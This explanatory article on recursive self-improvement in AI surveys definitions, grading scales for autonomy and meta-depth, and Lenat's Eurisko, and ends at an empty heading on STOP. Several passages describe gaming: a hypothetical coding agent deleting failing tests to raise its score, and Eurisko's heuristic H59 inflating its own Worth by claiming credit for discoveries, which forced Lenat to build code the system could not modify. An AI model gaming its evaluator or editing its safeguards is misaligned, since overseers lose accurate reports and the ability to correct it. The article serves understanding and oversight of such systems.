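# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems: how it is graded, and when a system may rewrite its own source code

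## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes and keeps changes that improve its ability to make further improvements. A change that makes a program better at repairing software is an improvement, and it is recursive if it also makes the program better at finding the next change to itself. The idea began in the 1960s as an argument about machines that nobody could build. By 2026, AI companies were using their own models to write code for the next ones, and several research groups had built agents that edit their own source code. People call all of this RSI, which explains much of the disagreement over whether it is far off or already under way.

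### Good's argument and the seed AI

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought people would then need to invent nothing more, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

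The philosopher David Chalmers later examined the argument's assumptions in *The Singularity* (2010). It assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it across systems. It also assumes that machines will use their design abilities, which a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention could stop. Chalmers also separated gains in intelligence from gains in speed. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast, and the first design takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers granted that physical limits would cut the series short.

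Whether gains compound and how fast they compound are separate questions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, notes that AI which speeds up AI research could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises with the level reached. The simplest case is dx/dt = kx². Its solution, x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), goes to infinity at the finite time t = 1/(kx₀), whereas exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, remains finite at any finite time. In finite natural systems, friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve well before that point. The report says it is unknown where friction would set in for automated AI research.

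Good's machine already surpasses its makers when the loop begins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, started with a less capable program that he called a "seed AI", which has some general intelligence and access to its own code, and whose improvements make it better at improving itself. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides any self-improving process into an improver and a content base. Biological evolution is an improver that works on genes, and the human brain is one that works on culture. In both cases the content accumulates and each addition makes others easier, but the improver stays roughly constant, so Yudkowsky called these processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content also make the improver more intelligent.

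He did not expect this to start quickly. While the AI can improve only a few small components, its human programmers do nearly all the useful work, and any second round of gains is small. He saw RSI as a consequence of having a seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". His emphasis on capacity has lasted. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still credits him with defining RSI as growth in a system's ability to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks.

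### What people now mean by the term

AI companies disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, a September 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, some leading laboratories use the term whenever AI contributes any feedback to the improvement of a model, while others reserve it for AI doing the work with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said a mild form has gone on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described the autonomous form as an AI that designs its next version, which then designs the version after that. Elon Musk said in March that each model at his company xAI builds its successor but that the process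 was not yet fully automated, so it qualified as RSI only under the looser definition.

Researchers have proposed tests that depend more on the process of improvement than on who is in charge. Under the test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a change that the system keeps must alter how the next improvement comes about. A search that tries thousands of programs under fixed rules is therefore only a precursor of RSI, however good the programs become. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also requires each successor to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. The producer must have contributed causally to the successor, and the pattern must hold over several generations.

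*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses a definition that sounds stricter, but a system can meet it without its improver getting any better from one round to the next. The definition requires the AI to improve itself better than its human creators can improve it. The work reports that its experiments met this standard through volume. The AI produced more training data than people could write and searched more designs than researchers could, although the human data and the human researchers were better when compared one for one.

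The loose definition covers most of the history of software, since programmers have long used existing compilers to build new ones. No laboratory in the Associated Press report claimed to have a system that meets the fully autonomous definition. A definition based on whether the improver changes is more useful for comparing actual systems, because only some of them meet it.

### Four changes that go by the name of self-improvement

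A small coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. When someone gives it a bug report, it edits the program, runs the tests and submits a patch.

Suppose the agent's first patch fails a test, and the agent reads the error message and fixes the patch. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement. It corrects one answer, but the agent is unchanged once the session ends and may make the same mistake the next day. Even this limited improvement depends on the error message. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, report that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that naive attempts can make the answers worse.

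Now suppose the agent also saves a reminder in its memory to update this project's database before running the tests. Later sessions start with the reminder and go better. The agent has changed its retained state. This is self-modification, which is any lasting change a system makes to its own code, prompts, memory or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), whether or not the change helps. But the agent's routine for deciding what to save has not changed.

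Now suppose a script runs every night, reads the day's failures and proposes edits to the agent's prompts and tools. The script is the improver. If the agent rewrites the script, for instance to group failures by cause before proposing edits, a different process produces every later edit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning robots, describes an improver φ that turns the learner's state x into a new state. The review uses "self-evolution" for systems that change only x and keep the change, and reserves "RSI" for systems that also revise φ.

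A revised improver may be no better than the old one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore separates the question of whether the system acts better from the question of whether the improved improver improves itself. A higher score is enough to answer the first question, but the second needs controls. Experimenters let the updated improver revise itself once with the knowledge it has gathered and once with that knowledge frozen, on equal budgets. The successor made with the gathered knowledge has to beat both the one made with frozen knowledge and the improver that produced it. A further control keeps the original improver while the rest of the system improves. Without such comparisons, a rising score on bug reports doesn't show whether the new script contributed to the rise.

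Finally, the agent might change the evaluator, here the test suite that scores its patches. It could make the scores more meaningful by adding a test for a case that everyone had overlooked. It could also delete a test that keeps failing, which would raise the scores without improving the agent. Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction here. Bounded self-refinement, in their terms, improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and nearly all the work they surveyed is of that kind. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and nothing fixed outside the system constrains it. The robotics review uses "RSI" more broadly, so a system that revised its improver but left the test suite untouched would qualify.

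When the agent is its own improver, an edit to its code changes both the retained state and the improver. If the coding agent does the nightly revision itself, for example, an edit that makes it better at finding bugs in other people's code may also make it better at finding bugs in its own.

### The parts of a loop

*Rehearse* (2026) describes one of the simplest loops: propose a change to some training code, run the training job, and keep the change if the metric improves. The weights and source code of the agent proposing the changes stay fixed throughout. Even this loop has all the parts of the more elaborate ones.

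| Part | What it does | In the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | Performs the task | The model and its harness |
| Improver | Proposes changes to the system | The nightly script |
| Evaluator | Scores a proposed change | The test suite |
| Gate | Turns the score into a decision to adopt or reject | "Adopt if more tests pass than before" |
| Retained result | Carries over into the next round | The edited prompt or tool |

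Some evaluators are more reliable than others. Chen and colleagues call an evaluator a "verifier" only if its results come with a guarantee, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs. They use "judge" for a learned or prompted model, whose assessment has no such guarantee. The coding agent's tests fall somewhere between the two because they give exact results for the cases they cover but don't check any others.

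Writers often treat the evaluator and the gate as the same thing, but teams can apply different gates to the same score. One team might adopt any patch that gains a point, while another might require the gain to appear in three separate runs and an engineer to sign off.

There is also a limit on what any gate can do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats the gate as a function V that compares the current agent p with a candidate q, and replaces p only if V(p, q) = 1. A perfect gate would be sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting all of them. The paper proves that no computable gate that always returns an answer can be both, once the agents are expressive enough to refer to themselves. Roughly, the proof supposes that a perfect V exists and that some program is better than p. By standard results in computability theory, it is then possible to write a q that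 computes V(p, q) and performs better than p exactly when V rejects q. V is therefore wrong about q whether it accepts or rejects it.

A gate that accepts or rejects every proposed change must therefore reject some good changes or accept some bad ones, and its designers have to choose which error they prefer. But the proof relies on a contrived candidate and does not show how often a bad but otherwise ordinary patch would pass an ordinary test suite.

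### How deep the rewriting goes, and how much people decide

Self-improvement loops can be graded by meta-depth and autonomy level. Meta-depth is how far up the chain of procedures the system can rewrite itself: its task code, the improver that edits the task code, or whatever revises the improver. Autonomy level is how much of the process the AI decides and carries out without people. Several groups have turned these measures into numbered scales.

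The answers can vary independently. If the coding agent rewrites its nightly script but an engineer must read and approve every line before it takes effect, the rewriting is deep but the autonomy is low. The agent could also add notes to its memory for six months without review, which is shallow rewriting with high autonomy. Bad notes can accumulate, but the routine that writes them stays as its programmers left it. In 2002, Yudkowsky used separate scales for how recursive the improvement is and for whether programmers or the AI drive it. Chen and colleagues likewise classify systems by what improves and, separately, by who validates the improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits outcomes and controls deployment, or nobody.

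In practice, greater depth may still weaken human control. If an improver proposes ten times as many patches, the same engineer must still approve each one but has a tenth of the time to review it.

### Where the "self" ends

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) by gains that feed the capacity for further gains. This can happen without any program rewriting its own source code. In a laboratory, one model might write training code while a second grades the results, engineers choose which experiments to fund, and a cluster of computers trains the successor. The successor is a new file, and the old model's weights never change. The process is still recursive if the successor helps the same staff and machines produce the next model faster. The paper treats "autonomous RSI", a loop that runs without the people, as a further and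 stronger claim. Genewein and colleagues also expect recursive effects well short of full automation, for example from AI that curates or creates better training data for the next model.

Salvaggio (2026) questions such a wide boundary in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a November 2026 essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. He asks what exactly the "self" is, and argues that where one draws the line around a system affects what one thinks it can do. He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because many copies of one model with the same training converge on the same tasks and amplify their own noise. Something outside the loop has to supply variety and a signal of what is better. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' human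 authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed.

The complaint about boundaries is fair, and the remedy is to state in each case what is inside the loop and can change, and what is outside it and stays fixed. If the "self" is a whole company, its self-improvement is weak evidence of what its model could do alone. The comparison with the microphone applies only to a system that writes its own evaluator and has no other source of correction. The coding agent, by contrast, runs real code against tests that somebody else wrote, and most systems in the survey by Chen and colleagues have some outside check. The experiment is stronger evidence against full autonomy than against a laboratory loop in which people supply the judgement the agents lacked. Salvaggio's remark that the recent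 gains are concentrated in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer, is harder to dismiss, because choosing what to research has no such check.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, raises a different objection. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* he called it "nonsense" to think that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself. He pointed out that self-improving programs have existed for decades in evolutionary computation and in reinforcement learning, where a system refines its behaviour in response to feedback. He argued that real RSI would require a system to improve its own training and hardware, and to test the results exhaustively in the real world.

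He is right about the history, but most of those older programs improve their solutions using a fixed procedure, which makes them weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense. Some evolutionary programs do adjust their own mutation rates, so the distinction is not exact. His requirements about hardware and testing concern how far a loop could go. A coding agent that improves its improver on rented chips is still recursive, though it will reach its limits sooner, and Good's explosion would need much more. The recent result that Live Science describes fits this reading. A system called A-Evolve-Training worked on a 30-billion-parameter language model for four rounds and used the results of each to change how it approached later experiments. The model's benchmark performance improved modestly.

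Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, doubted in the same article that there would ever be a clear point at which AI became independent of human developers. If responsibility shifts gradually, she said, there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

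## Scales for grading autonomy and depth

Researchers have proposed numbered scales for tracking the gradual handover of AI development from humans to AI, but these scales differ more than their similar labels suggest. Depending on the scale, "Level 2" can describe a program that made itself run faster, one that chooses its own upgrades, or one that revised the procedure that produces its upgrades.

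Two invented coding agents show the differences. The first, the *prompt editor*, can rewrite only its own prompts, and it keeps the edits without anyone reviewing them. The second, the *supervised reviser*, proposes changes to its improver, the script that edits the rest of the agent. An engineer must approve every change to the script or the rest of the agent before it takes effect.

### Yampolskiy's three levels

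The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted self-improving software into three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). At the lowest level, self-modification, a program changes its own code without getting better at anything. Some computer viruses do this to avoid detection. At the second level, weak self-improvement, the program gets better at its work, for instance by tuning itself to its users or to the machine it runs on. At the third level, strong or recursive self-improvement, the program can repeatedly replace its algorithm with a completely different one.

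Yampolskiy's example of the second level is an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into efficient machine code. If programmers run it on its own source code, the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second another 3%. After a few more passes the gains stop, because the compiler still applies only the optimisations that its programmers wrote, and it has already applied them all to itself.

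Yampolskiy also ruled out linear scaling as RSI, because a system that scales in this way does not become better at improving itself. This reason implies a test of whether the system gets better at improving itself, which is different from testing whether it replaces its algorithm. A program could switch to an entirely new algorithm and be no better at finding the next one, or it could get slightly better at improving itself without replacing its algorithm. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) restates the three levels using the test of whether a system gets better at improving itself. It puts virtually all current language-model agents at the second level and reports that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third.

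This makes Yampolskiy's second level very broad. It includes both Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code of its own harness. Zhang and colleagues also sort agents by the layer they modify: prompts, memory and skills, weights, or harness code. Self-Refine is at the prompt layer, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is at the harness layer, the deepest of the four.

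His levels also depend on results. An agent that rewrote its whole improver and got worse would be at the lowest level, with the viruses, even though it had changed more of itself than most agents can. That is reasonable for measuring progress, but anyone worried about losing control of an agent would also want to know about the failed rewrite.

### Five stages of handover

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (2026), by Duan and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, grades systems from Level 1 to Level 5. Live Science noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The stages below follow the outline in CNA's September 2026 news report, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

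| Stage | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| First | Carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed |
| Second | Chooses how to upgrade itself |
| Third and fourth | Works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after deployment |
| Fifth | Keeps refining the methods that it uses to improve AI |

The first four stages mostly measure autonomy, since at each one the AI takes over decisions that people used to make. The fifth adds depth, because the AI changes the improver. Combining the two in one scale makes sense if systems gain autonomy before depth, but the supervised reviser changes its improver while an engineer still makes every final decision.

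Reaching the fifth stage doesn't mean the refined methods are any better. Duan and colleagues therefore distinguish structural from effective recursion, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Recursion is structural when a later round of improvement inherits a revision and runs under it. It is effective when an independent assessment also finds that the revision produces better successors on a comparable budget.

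Suppose the supervised reviser rewrites its script to group failures by cause, and an engineer approves the new version. Once that script proposes the next month's edits, the recursion is structural. To show that the recursion is also effective, the engineers would have to run the old and new scripts from the same starting agent, a comparison known as a swap test. A structural Level 5 system might be no better at improving itself than it was at the start, but it would still be harder to predict than a system with a fixed improver, because its engineers did not write the procedure that now changes it.

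According to CNA, Duan and colleagues expect progress through the stages to vary widely by field, with a fairly clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery. One company could therefore be at different stages in different parts of its work. The share of work that AI does can describe this better than a single level. Anthropic, for example, reported that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, though the Los Angeles Times noted that Claude still does this under human supervision.

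### What changes, and who checks it

The survey by Chen and colleagues avoids ranking systems on one line. Its two classifications, by what improves and by who validates the improvement, form the sides of a grid. The first side has four categories:

- **Deployment-time self-evolution**, in which a system improves while in use, by revising answers, adjusting weights for a particular query, or changing its own harness, skills and memory (393 papers).
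- **Training-time self-iteration**, in which a model generates data or rewards and then trains on them (340 papers).
- **Self-evaluation**, in which the thing that improves is the evaluator (318 papers).
- **Auto Research**, in which the system does AI research itself, up to improving the methods in the other three categories (139 papers).

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The table's rows are the three forms of validation listed earlier, and nearly all the work is in the middle row, where a person audits outcomes. The row without human review has few entries in any category. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential cell in that row to be the one where a system rewrites its own evaluator.

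The grid keeps autonomy separate but captures depth poorly. Deployment-time self-evolution includes both an agent that corrects one draft and an agent that rewrites its harness, although only the second makes a lasting change. An improver in the harness could also belong there, or under Auto Research if the system treats the search for a better improver as research. The counts are also approximate, because the survey used keyword rules to categorize papers and a single annotator to correct the errors.

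A survey by Wang and colleagues defines five levels, L0 to L4, by what a system changes, from its outputs to its evaluation criteria. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the survey's main principle as matching each level to external audits and controls suited to the part that changed. An audit must use tasks that played no part in choosing the change. For example, if the prompt editor keeps a new prompt because it helped with ten bug reports, its developers would need to test the prompt on other bug reports. If an agent rewrites its test suite, the developers need a grader that the agent did not write, because the new suite might be wrong about every task, including any they add.

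Chen, Zhu and Zheng use four categories that are close to those levels and match the four changes in the earlier coding agent example. They point out that one system can make several of these changes at once. Assigning it a single level would record only the highest-level change and omit, for instance, that an agent that edits its improver also edits its memory without review.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) introduce a taxonomy for policymakers. Because it classifies activity relevant to RSI, it can cover work that people and several models share. They also find that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

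Sarma and colleagues also found that nobody in the industry, including the leading laboratories and the main hardware vendors, systematically reports how much of the work is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Outsiders need these figures to place a laboratory on any scale of autonomy. Without them, a published grade depends largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

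### A scale for robots

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, built their scale from separate criteria and then numbered the combinations. They divide a robot into a task-execution system, which does the work, and an improvement procedure, Φ, which can change both the task-execution system and itself. The task-execution system consists of the learned weights, Θ, and the harness, H. If D is the robot's store of experience, round k of improvement is

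(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁).

Φₖ appears twice on the right because it makes the changes and can also change itself. In a robot with a fixed improver, Φₖ₊₁ equals Φₖ in every round, and only the weights and harness change.

The middle four levels depend on whether Φ changes and on how widely the gains apply:

| | Gain on the same task | Gain across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task-execution system changes | L1 | L3 |
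| The improvement procedure also changes | L2 | L4 |

L0 covers robots that keep no changes of their own, and robots whose lasting changes depend on people stepping in or labelling data. An L5 robot meets the conditions for L4 and also shows recursive gain, which means that each new version of Φ must produce a better robot than the previous version did when given the same starting generation, experience and budget. An outside evaluator scores the result, and Φ cannot read, train on or modify that evaluator. The gain must come from physical experience, either real or in a physics simulator.

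Two of the definitions are strict enough to exclude many systems. Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it needs, so picking up a cup from a table and from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking the cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot must also open the door. By this rule, Eureka, a system that writes reward functions for robot training, did not show a gain across tasks. Its developers used it on 29 tasks, but they optimised and tested each reward on a single task. ASPIRE did show a gain across tasks, because it built a library of skills on short tasks and then used the library on longer tasks that combine those skills. Zhou and colleagues examined seven evaluation protocols in this way, and only two established improvement across tasks.

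Zhou and colleagues are equally strict about what counts as changing the improver. Many robots use a classifier that judges whether an attempt succeeded, and they retrain it as new data arrives. If the training procedure stays the same, the robot is only using its existing improver. A robot changes its improver when it changes the procedure itself, such as the training objective or the rule for selecting candidates, and keeps that change for later rounds. They found no system in the literature that met their full definition of RSI.

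The numbering suggests an order that the criteria don't support. An L2 robot revises its improver but has gained on only one task, while an L3 robot has a fixed improver but gains that carry over to other tasks, so neither is clearly more advanced. Zhou and colleagues themselves cite another survey, in which Wu and colleagues warn against collapsing independent dimensions into a single ladder of autonomy.

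*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, the review of learning robots discussed earlier, has a scale from L0 to L3 that grades only the evidence. At L0, the robot adapts within an attempt and loses the adaptation at the next reset. L1 requires a gain that lasts into later, independent attempts. L2 requires the robot to have revised its own improvement process and used the revision in later updates. L3 requires a controlled test in which the revised improver produces larger gains than the old one. Human involvement is a separate entry that doesn't affect the level. L3 has a different meaning on the scale by Zhou and colleagues, where it describes a system whose improver never changed.

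*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires researchers who claim that a successor benefits from a change to show that it inherited the change and uses it. The prompt editor might save a long list of advice and then score higher because its next ten tasks happened to be easy. If the agent never loads the advice, the list did not cause the improvement.

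### Meta-depth

Most of these scales combine depth with something else, such as results, human involvement or success on new tasks, but meta-depth measures only depth. A system that cannot retain any change to itself has a depth of 0. The ladder below uses the example of the coding agent with a nightly script that proposes edits, and adds a monthly routine that revises the script.

| Meta-depth | What the system can rewrite | Example of the deepest edit |
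|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its task code, including prompts, tools and memory | Changing the prompt for fixing bugs |
| 2 | Its improver as well | Changing how the nightly script groups failures |
| 3 | Whatever revises the improver as well | Changing how the monthly routine chooses revisions to the script |

In principle the scale has no top level, because programmers can always add a procedure that revises the last one. They can also avoid adding procedures by having the agent improve itself, and then a single change to its code could affect every row of the table.

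In a paper that reports many levels of self-improvement, "levels" might refer to either of two measures. *Editable depth* is the number of levels that the system may rewrite. *Stacked depth* is the number of layers that one fixed operation produces. Suppose engineers write a permanent instruction: "Write a program that improves the program you are given." Applying it to a bug-fixing program produces an improver. Applying it to the improver produces a program that improves the improver, and a third application adds another layer of stacked depth.

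The stacked depth is now three, but if the system may rewrite only the bug-fixing program, its editable depth is one. The permanent instruction also limits every layer. If the instruction is to judge programs by speed alone, all three layers can inherit that mistake, and the system cannot change the instruction to correct it. The agent that is its own improver has no stack, but it can rewrite all of its code, including any rules there for judging its own edits.

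Greater depth does not extend what a system could compute in principle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers all the yes-or-no problems that some program could solve using the information the whole evolving system can consult. No matter how the system revises its solver, evaluator or improver by computable means, any solver that always returns an answer can solve only problems in that set. To solve others, the system would need a new source of information that no program could compute from what it can already consult, such as a teacher.

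This theorem places no limit on running time or memory, but practical interest in self-improvement is mostly about speed and efficiency. Lu also ran a small experiment on efficiency, in which a program learned a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions. One version had a fixed method for choosing questions, and another could revise its method and keep the revision. After a shift in the kinds of input that were common, the revisable version could guarantee its answers on about 50% of inputs, averaged over the learning process, against 9% for the fixed one. But a simple rule that picked the best question for the current sample of inputs did better than both and used less computation, so in this case starting with a good method worked better than revising a poor one. All of the versions had learned the hidden rule after 12 questions.

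### The two agents on every scale

For the robot scale, the comparison below leaves aside the requirement for physical experience.

| Scale | Prompt editor | Supervised reviser |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of 2015 | Weak self-improvement if its edits help, otherwise self-modification | Strong self-improvement if its improver gets better at improving it |
| Five stages of handover | About the second stage | Fifth by what it changes, much lower by who decides |
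| Grid, what improves | Deployment-time self-evolution | The same, or Auto Research |
| Grid, who validates | Nobody outside the system | A person, for each change |
| Five levels matched to audits | Above the bottom, below the top | Probably higher, still below the top |
| Robot scale | L1, or L3 if its gains carry over to other tasks | L0 |
| Evidence scale | L1 if later attempts go better | L2 once an approved revision guides later changes, L3 after a controlled test |
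| Editable meta-depth | 1 | 2, with approval |

Neither agent crosses either of the two lines that Sarma and colleagues describe, because people choose what each agent works on and neither agent designs a new model.

The scales differ most on the supervised reviser, which is at the bottom of the robot scale and at or near the top of several others. Zhou and colleagues wanted to credit only improvement that happens without people. They list the human choice of which update to adopt among the ways that robots still depend on people, so the supervised reviser most naturally fits L0, although approving a change is not quite the same as stepping in or labelling data.

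Suppose the company then drops the approval step to save time. If the agent's changes help, it goes from L0 to L2 or L4 on the robot scale without any change to its code. Anyone following only that scale would have had no warning that the agent could already rewrite its improver. On the three levels of 2015, the agent's grade would stay the same when the engineer stopped checking, although that might be the most important event in its history. A person responsible for the agent would want to know both whether it can rewrite its improver and whether anyone checks its changes.

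The prompt editor has a depth of 1 only if its instructions for choosing edits are outside the prompt it rewrites. If the prompt for fixing bugs also contains those instructions, rewriting it changes the improver, and the depth is at least 2. The robot scale would not capture this. Zhou and colleagues assign anything the robot uses to carry out tasks to the task-execution system, and count a component as part of the improver only if nothing else uses it. A shared prompt therefore belongs to the task-execution system, even when it shapes every later improvement. This is a larger problem for language-model agents, many of which use the same model and instructions to carry out tasks and to improve themselves, than for robots with a separate training procedure.

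The scales also differ in how they classify changes to the evaluator. If the supervised reviser proposed deleting a test that its patches keep failing, this would count as a change to the improvement procedure on the robot scale, with the special condition that the outside evaluator must judge it. On the five levels matched to audits, a change to the evaluation criteria is at the top. The grid has a separate category for evaluators. The change doesn't affect meta-depth, because the evaluator scores edits rather than producing them. An agent with a depth of 1 that controls its own tests could be harder to trust than one with a depth of 3 that can't change its tests.

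Separate entries for depth, approval, evaluator and evidence would prevent most of these confusions, but would still describe a system at only one moment, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their own grid. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods occupies three cells, with no record that this was one continuous development. The grid also takes the system's objective as given, so it cannot show whether that objective is still the right one. Chen and colleagues considered adding continuity of method as a third dimension, but knew of no measurement in the 1,250 papers that could fill it in.

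## Eurisko and STOP: programs that improve their own improver

The most direct way to change an improver is to run it on itself. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, did this with Eurisko, a program built from rules of thumb that could rewrite its own rules. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* with a short program that calls a language model. Both systems produced better improvers under some conditions, but both also produced changes that raised a score without improving anything.

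### Heuristics as editable objects

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that searched for mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of Lisp code. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which experiments to try and to judge which results were interesting. Lenat, in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), called them "compiled hindsight". AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's remedy was to have Eurisko explore heuristics as another subject.

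Eurisko stores every concept as a "unit", a record with named slots, as Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983). The slots of a heuristic hold its conditions, its actions, notes on how long it takes to run, and a Worth between 0 and 1000. Eurisko adjusts Worth with experience. In a war game, the unit for a weapon called the energy gun started with a Worth of 500 and fell to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it. When several heuristics apply to a task, Eurisko tends to prefer those with higher Worth.

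The program runs three nested loops. It picks a topic, such as number theory or games, then a task from that topic's agenda, then heuristics that might help with the task. After each task it records what happened and may put the task back on the agenda with new reasons to try it again.

### Heuristics that edit heuristics

In Eurisko, Lenat treated rules about rules like any other rules. One of the program's heuristics was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. A heuristic is a kind of operator, so this one could apply to other heuristics, and in one run it applied to a heuristic called H12.

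Eurisko put the task of generalising H12 on its agenda. H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, which joined several conditions with AND. Another heuristic replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, and the test took about as long to run. Eurisko therefore deleted the new version.

Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most such rules would be wrong or too broad, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

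These rules affected every later attempt to edit a heuristic. If the heuristics that design ships or find theorems are the improver, a rule about how to edit them is part of what revises the improver, which puts Eurisko at a meta-depth of 3. It could in principle go further, because Lenat had also stored the three loops as units so that the program could rewrite its own control code, but he reported that these rewrites always resulted in bugs.

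### The heuristic that took credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of each high-worth conjecture that appeared. Lenat could not see at first why H59 was rated so highly.

Selection alone was enough to produce this result. Eurisko generated many variants and favoured those with high Worth, so a heuristic that could raise its own Worth directly had an advantage over one that had to discover something. Lenat found this particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard written there. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

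A different heuristic classed all machine-written heuristics as terrible and marked them for elimination. By luck, it was one of the first Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for the science-fiction war game Traveller, in which players design fleets on a fixed budget. Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982.

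Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat was content with this because he wanted to win the tournament, but he acknowledged that little of it would apply to real ships.

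The result is weak evidence that Eurisko could improve itself unaided. Lenat entered the 146 units for the game by hand. He reviewed the results about every 12 hours during 1,300 hours of computing, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and kept 200 that proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. It found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found what was easy to find there, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

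Editing heuristics was also harder than editing mathematics. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp definition often yields another meaningful concept. But the conditions and actions of many heuristics ran to more than a page of code, and the same kinds of edit almost always made them useless or worse. Lenat solved this by dividing the code among dozens of specialised slots. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce good heuristics again. The set of slots had to keep growing, though, by roughly one new kind for every seven heuristics Eurisko found.

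Lenat was optimistic in 1983, but Eurisko did not lead to a program that kept improving by itself. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that the "automated super-mathematicians" that AM had seemed to promise never appeared, and described Eurisko as Lenat's attempt to explain and fix AM's problems. The same year, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a learning program must start with a large body of knowledge and expand it. Lenat came to regard AM and Eurisko as failures at sustained discovery, and moved on to Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge on a very large scale.

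### STOP's recursion

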